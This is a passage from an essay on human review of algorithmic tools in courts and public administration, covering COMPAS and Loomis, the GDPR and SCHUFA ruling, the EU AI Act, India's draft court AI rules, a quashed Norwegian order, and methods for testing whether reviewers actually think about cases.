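Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which everyone works both with and without the AI. Separate groups would be better for studying moral skill, because whatever people learned or lost in the first period of a crossover trial would carry over into the second. Trainee probation officers would be good participants, since they are still learning and will soon make recommendations about real people. They could decide two cases a week for six months, using old cases so that mistakes would not harm any defendant. One group would work unaided, another would see an AI's verdict with its reasons, and a third would use an AI that asked questions and raised counterarguments without giving a verdict.

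All three groups would take the same tests before the six months, just after losing the AI, and three months later. The tests should include the Defining Issues Test and files containing an important fact that nobody points out, like the returned phone. Officers would explain each decision in their own words and apply their reasons to a new case. Showing them good and bad arguments against their decisions would test whether only the good ones changed their minds. Markers would not know who had used which AI. They would look for overlooked facts and inconsistencies, which people can identify without agreeing on how much risk justifies jail.

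The study would have to be large. By a common rule of thumb, a study needs about 16/d² people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups. For a small difference of 0.2, that is 400 people per group, or 1,200 across three groups. If a quarter dropped out, the researchers would need to start with 1,600, and they might have to recruit from several countries.

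To separate lost ability from lost effort, the researchers could pay every officer a bonus for careful work on half of the test files. If officers who had seen verdicts did worse than the unaided group only on files without a bonus, they would have lost the habit of making an effort. If they also did worse on files with a bonus, and hadn't recovered three months later, that would be strong evidence of moral deskilling. The questions would count as training only if the officers who had faced them outperformed the unaided group after the AI was gone. The researchers would also have to record how much each officer used the AI, because a finding of no harm would mean little if most officers had ignored it.

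## Does a legal duty of human review keep judgment real?

Many governments let officials use an algorithm only with human review, which means a person must check or make the final decision after the automated recommendation. This rule protects moral deliberation only if the reviewer forms her own view, and her signature on an order doesn't show whether she did.

### The warnings in Loomis

In February 2013, Wisconsin police caught Eric Loomis driving a car that someone had used in a shooting. He pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer. COMPAS rated him high risk, and the judge considered the score before sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, arguing that he couldn't challenge a score whose workings were a trade secret and that the tool wrongly took his sex into account.

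The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in 2016. It held that a risk score may inform a sentence, but that a judge may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. She must also give other reasons that support the sentence on their own. Any report containing a COMPAS score must warn her in writing that:

- the company does not disclose how it weighs the factors
- the score describes groups of offenders, not this individual
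- nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's own population
- some studies suggest that it may rate minority offenders too high
- the tool needs regular monitoring and updating.

The distinction between informing a sentence and determining it is hard to apply. A score can inform sentences only if it sometimes changes one, and it is most likely to do so when the other reasons are evenly balanced. A judge can then always find independent reasons for either sentence. She could cite the nineteen-year-old's robbery if she sent him to prison and his youth if she didn't, even if the score had determined her choice.

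Loomis's sentence stood partly because the trial judge said he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. He may have been right, but people don't judge this reliably. In the first ChatGPT experiment on the trolley problem, when participants said what they would have decided without the advice, their answers leaned towards the advice they had just read.

The required warnings are almost all about accuracy. Judges won't learn from any of them that youth can be a reason for leniency as well as a sign of danger, or that someone had to choose where "high risk" begins. The "Verify" reminder failed in Skitka's experiment, which suggests that a printed warning may do little even about accuracy.

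### Scores and reviewers in European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". A company may make such a decision only if the person affected consents, a contract requires it or a law allows it. The person can then usually ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. A lender might try to avoid these rules by having an employee approve every refusal the software proposes.

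The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA told her the score but not how it weighed the factors, and argued that only the bank had made a decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise, she might have been unable to get an explanation, because SCHUFA wouldn't have owed her one and the bank couldn't have given one.

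Under the ruling, it matters how much the person making the final decision relies on the score, not only that a person makes it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. Reliance is much less obvious in Virginia, where judges reject about half of the tool's recommendations for leniency. Yet the tool still changed sentences near its cutoff. A court that considered only how often officials agree with a score could miss this influence. The GDPR doesn't cover criminal courts, although a separate EU directive has a similar limit on purely automated decisions.

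The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further by describing what a reviewer must be able to do. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, including some that help judges research and interpret facts and law. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Another article requires organisations that use the systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

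The Act set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as those in courts, so they may not be in force yet.

Article 14 mostly creates the conditions for judgment. A court could buy a well-designed system, train its judges and give them full authority to override it, and the judges might still approve every recommendation. Knowing about automation bias also helps only partly, as it did for Skitka's students.

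### India's draft rules

India's Supreme Court has proposed stricter rules for judges. Its *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026), published for comment in June, would keep AI "strictly subservient to human judgment". The Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) still described the rules as a draft in late November.

The draft bans risk scoring outright, including scores used to decide bail or predict reoffending, and no authority could relax the ban. COMPAS would presumably be illegal, but the PSA might not be, because the ban covers scores from AI systems and a clerk can add up the PSA by hand.

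The rules are less strict about AI advice on sentencing than about AI predictions of reoffending. An AI system may not sentence anyone without a human in the process, and judges must treat its output as advisory and evaluate the question independently. Subject to official approval, a judge could apparently read a sentence recommended by an AI but not its estimate that a man has a 25% chance of reoffending. This seems backwards if the worry is deference, because explicit recommendations tend to produce stronger automation bias than estimates do.

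The draft also makes officials solely accountable for decisions they make with AI. An official who relied on an invented precedent could not offer the AI's hallucination as a defence. Officials must take reasonable care to verify AI output, but they may skip verification if they record their reasons in writing. Indian courts have millions of pending cases, so officials could easily come to give "pressure of work" as the standard reason.

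### A warning and a quashed order in Norway

Norway's courts have been trying out Microsoft Copilot Chat, a general-purpose assistant. *Sluttrapport* (2025), from Domstoladministrasjonen, the agency that runs the courts, describes the assistant's introduction and opens with a summary that Copilot wrote. The agency has since drafted guidance that would let judges use AI to summarise facts, check consistency and prepare templates from earlier cases.

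The Norwegian Bar Association objected in October 2026. According to Gräsberg (2026), in *Norska advokatsamfundet om AI*, it warned of automation bias and told the agency that a well-written, seemingly balanced draft "can set the premises for the further analysis", even if the judge meant to use AI only as a tool. The association wants judges not to use AI to weigh evidence, apply the law or draft their reasons. It might accept AI for language and structure once the judge has finished the text herself. This is a stricter form of deciding before seeing the advice, because the judge never gets an AI opinion on the case.

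A case from the month before suggests how a draft could set the premises for a decision. Rett24's *Kjennelse opphevet etter KI-mistanke* (2026) reports on a tax dispute between the Ineos smelting works and the municipality of Ullensvang. A district court dismissed part of the claim in an order containing nine paragraphs of arguments that Ineos had never made. The order left out the one argument Ineos did make and attributed to the municipality, which had won, an argument it had never used.

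Ineos suspected that the judge had used AI. Rett24 ran the order through a detection program, which rated the summary of the parties' arguments as entirely machine-written and the court's own assessment as entirely human-written. Detectors make mistakes, and nobody has established that the judge used AI. But if the program was right, the judge wrote the assessment personally and still failed to address Ineos's argument, perhaps because the summary omitted it, though judges can also overlook arguments without using AI.

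The municipality said the errors had not affected the result. The Gulating Court of Appeal still quashed the order, because the reasons were inadequate whatever had caused the errors. The errors were easy to detect because both parties knew what they had argued. They would have had much less to complain about if the summary had been accurate but had given one good argument too little emphasis.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

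Ben Green, who ran the bail and loan experiments with Chen, thinks most laws of this kind rest on a mistake. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills, guidelines and manuals from around the world. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and the most demanding require "meaningful" human involvement. Washington State, for example, allows agencies to use facial recognition for certain important decisions only with "meaningful human review".

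Green first argues that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require. They follow bad advice, reject good advice, and often can't tell how accurate an algorithm is. Green also observes that governments defend algorithms as "evidence-based" but rarely offer evidence that human oversight works.

The second step is that ineffective review does harm. Legislators who would refuse to let a flawed tool decide cases by itself may accept it once a person has the final say. If the tool then makes a mistake, the agency and the seller can blame the official who failed to catch it. India's draft would make this easier by placing accountability "exclusively" on the official, though it would also ban unexplainable systems in cases that affect someone's liberty.

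Later research supports a modest version of the first step. American judges often override risk tools, so they don't simply obey them, but most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied made worse forecasts when they overrode the tool. Call screeners in Allegheny County, however, were less likely to follow scores that a technical fault had made wrong. People can evidently catch errors in some settings, but these findings don't justify a law that assumes they will in every setting.

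Green proposes moving the main check from the individual official to the institution, rather than banning algorithms or letting them decide alone. An agency would first have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision. It would also have to show evidence that the algorithm improves officials' decisions and that any planned human oversight works. It could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved its case.

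Some of the tools in earlier sections would have difficulty meeting this standard. In Dane County, seeing the PSA left the judge's error rates largely unchanged, so the trial provides little evidence of improvement. The Colorado risk score that Grimon and Mills tested would do better, because injuries fell among children whose teams could see the score.

The main drawback of Green's proposal is delay. Pennsylvania's hearings took more than three years, and in the meantime people suffer from officials' mistakes if those officials judge badly without a tool. India's draft reverses the burden of proof. It presumes in favour of adopting AI, and an authority that refuses to allow a system must give written reasons. But it also requires impact assessments before approval and audits at least once a year, which are institutional checks of the kind Green favours. Judges and officials would carry out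 these checks, and the public would not vote on each system.

### Do people mind if the review is brief?

Green's second step depends partly on whether a nominal reviewer makes a tool more acceptable. Benjamin Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, which reports two experiments with 7,651 people. Participants judged the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say.

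*Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, an announcement in the Dutch law journal NJB of a research talk, describes research that varied whether a judge reviewed the case thoroughly or briefly, with and without an algorithm. People considered the algorithm less fair than the human judge, but giving a human the final say removed the difference, even when that person's scrutiny was minimal.

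The gap disappeared among white and conservative participants but only narrowed among Black liberals. Black liberals may trust human judges less to begin with, so adding one would reassure them less. They may also have heard more about biased risk scores. An average across all participants would hide the doubts of a group that American courts have often treated badly.

Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a bad process look legitimate. The result fits Green's fear well, although it concerns perceptions and can't show how good any review was. It also doesn't prove that people were fooled. Some may have cared mainly that a person was answerable for the decision, which a brief review achieves as well as a long one. Others may have assumed that an experienced judge would slow down if something looked wrong. Participants weren't facing jail themselves,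 and they might have judged a two-minute review differently if they had been.

The finding also poses a problem for Green's alternative. If a human signature reassures people this easily, they may also approve a poor tool at a public hearing. His demand for evidence that the oversight works matters more than the vote, because opponents can invoke it when an agency promises that a judge will always make the final decision.

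### What a reviewer is still good for

Accuracy is only one reason to require human review. A named judge can be questioned, criticised and in some places voted out, whereas a county can only replace its software. The judge owes the defendant an answer when he asks why he is in jail, and if she can't give one, he has something specific to complain about.

Review also gives appeal courts reasoning to examine. The Norwegian order failed because a court must state the parties' arguments and respond to them. If a program had issued only a result, under rules that required no reasons, Ineos could have disputed the outcome but not how the court reached it.

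Human review also leaves room for mercy. Green accepts that officials face a real conflict between treating everyone alike and responding to the person in front of them, and that algorithms can't adapt to unforeseen circumstances. A judge who may depart from a recommendation can spare the robber who returned the phone. She may do this in only one case in a hundred, but the person she spares will have good reason to be glad. The same power lets her be harsher for bad reasons, as Virginia's judges seem to have been towards black offenders, so its use should be monitored.

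These are good arguments for having a human reviewer, but they all assume that she thinks about the case. A judge who approves everything without thinking is answerable in name only. She will never notice the phone, and an appeal court will have no reasoning of hers to correct.

### How a court could check

The easiest thing to count is how often reviewers override the tool. A rate near zero looks suspicious, but it could also mean that the tool is nearly always right. A higher rate can mislead just as badly. Suppose that 100 of a tool's 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and compare three reviewers, one of whom picks her overrides at random:

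| | Approves everything | Overrides carefully | Overrides at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 0 | 80 | 10 |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 0 | 20 | 90 |
| Mistakes left at the end | 100 | 40 | 180 |

The careful and random reviewers have the same override rate, but the random one makes more than four times as many mistakes and does worse than someone who never reads the file. Both would meet an agency's target of 10% overrides. The table's comparison also depends on knowing which recommendations are wrong, and nobody knows that for a value judgment.

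Written reasons reveal more, because other people can check whether they fit the facts and whether the same judge applied them last week. But a judge can write good reasons for a decision she has already made, and a language model can write them for her in seconds. Reasons may also reassure people more than they should. According to its title, a 2026 study by Henning and Langenbach, listed by Erasmus University Rotterdam, found that providing reasons makes public decisions seem fairer. Courts could learn more by asking a judge to explain her decision aloud, without notes, and then apply the same reasoning to a slightly different case, though this would take time and few judges would welcome it.

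Computers can automatically record how long a reviewer spends on a file. A reviewer who spends four seconds on a twenty-page file has not read it. In less extreme cases, time is weak evidence of careful review, because an experienced judge may need two minutes for a case that takes a new judge twenty, and a file can stay open while the reviewer is away. Some reviewers will also wait before clicking once they know that someone is timing them.

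A more direct test is to plant errors. A court could slip in a defendant's file that lists another man's convictions, or a recommendation to detain someone at 12% risk when the county's threshold is 20%, and see who notices. Airport security agencies similarly insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of bags. To avoid jailing anyone by mistake, the court would have to use closed cases or step in before the order took effect.

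However, a test of this kind needs many planted errors. A judge who misses 14% of them still has about a one-in-twenty chance of catching 20 out of 20, so a perfect score on a short test is weaker evidence than it seems. Judges who suspect a test will also read more carefully than usual. And because the errors have to be ones that everybody recognises as errors, the test measures whether a judge checks facts and rules, but not whether she has considered if 20% is the right threshold.

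A court could test whether reviewers still weigh moral considerations by giving many judges the same closed file and recommendation, and adding to half of the copies that the robber returned the phone. If both groups decided alike, the recommendation might have stopped the judges from thinking about the returned phone, or they might have considered it and decided that it didn't matter. To tell the difference, the court would also need judges to decide both versions of the file without a recommendation. If the returned phone changed those judges' decisions but not the decisions of judges who saw the recommendation, human review in that court would be failing to protect moral judgment as it was supposed to.
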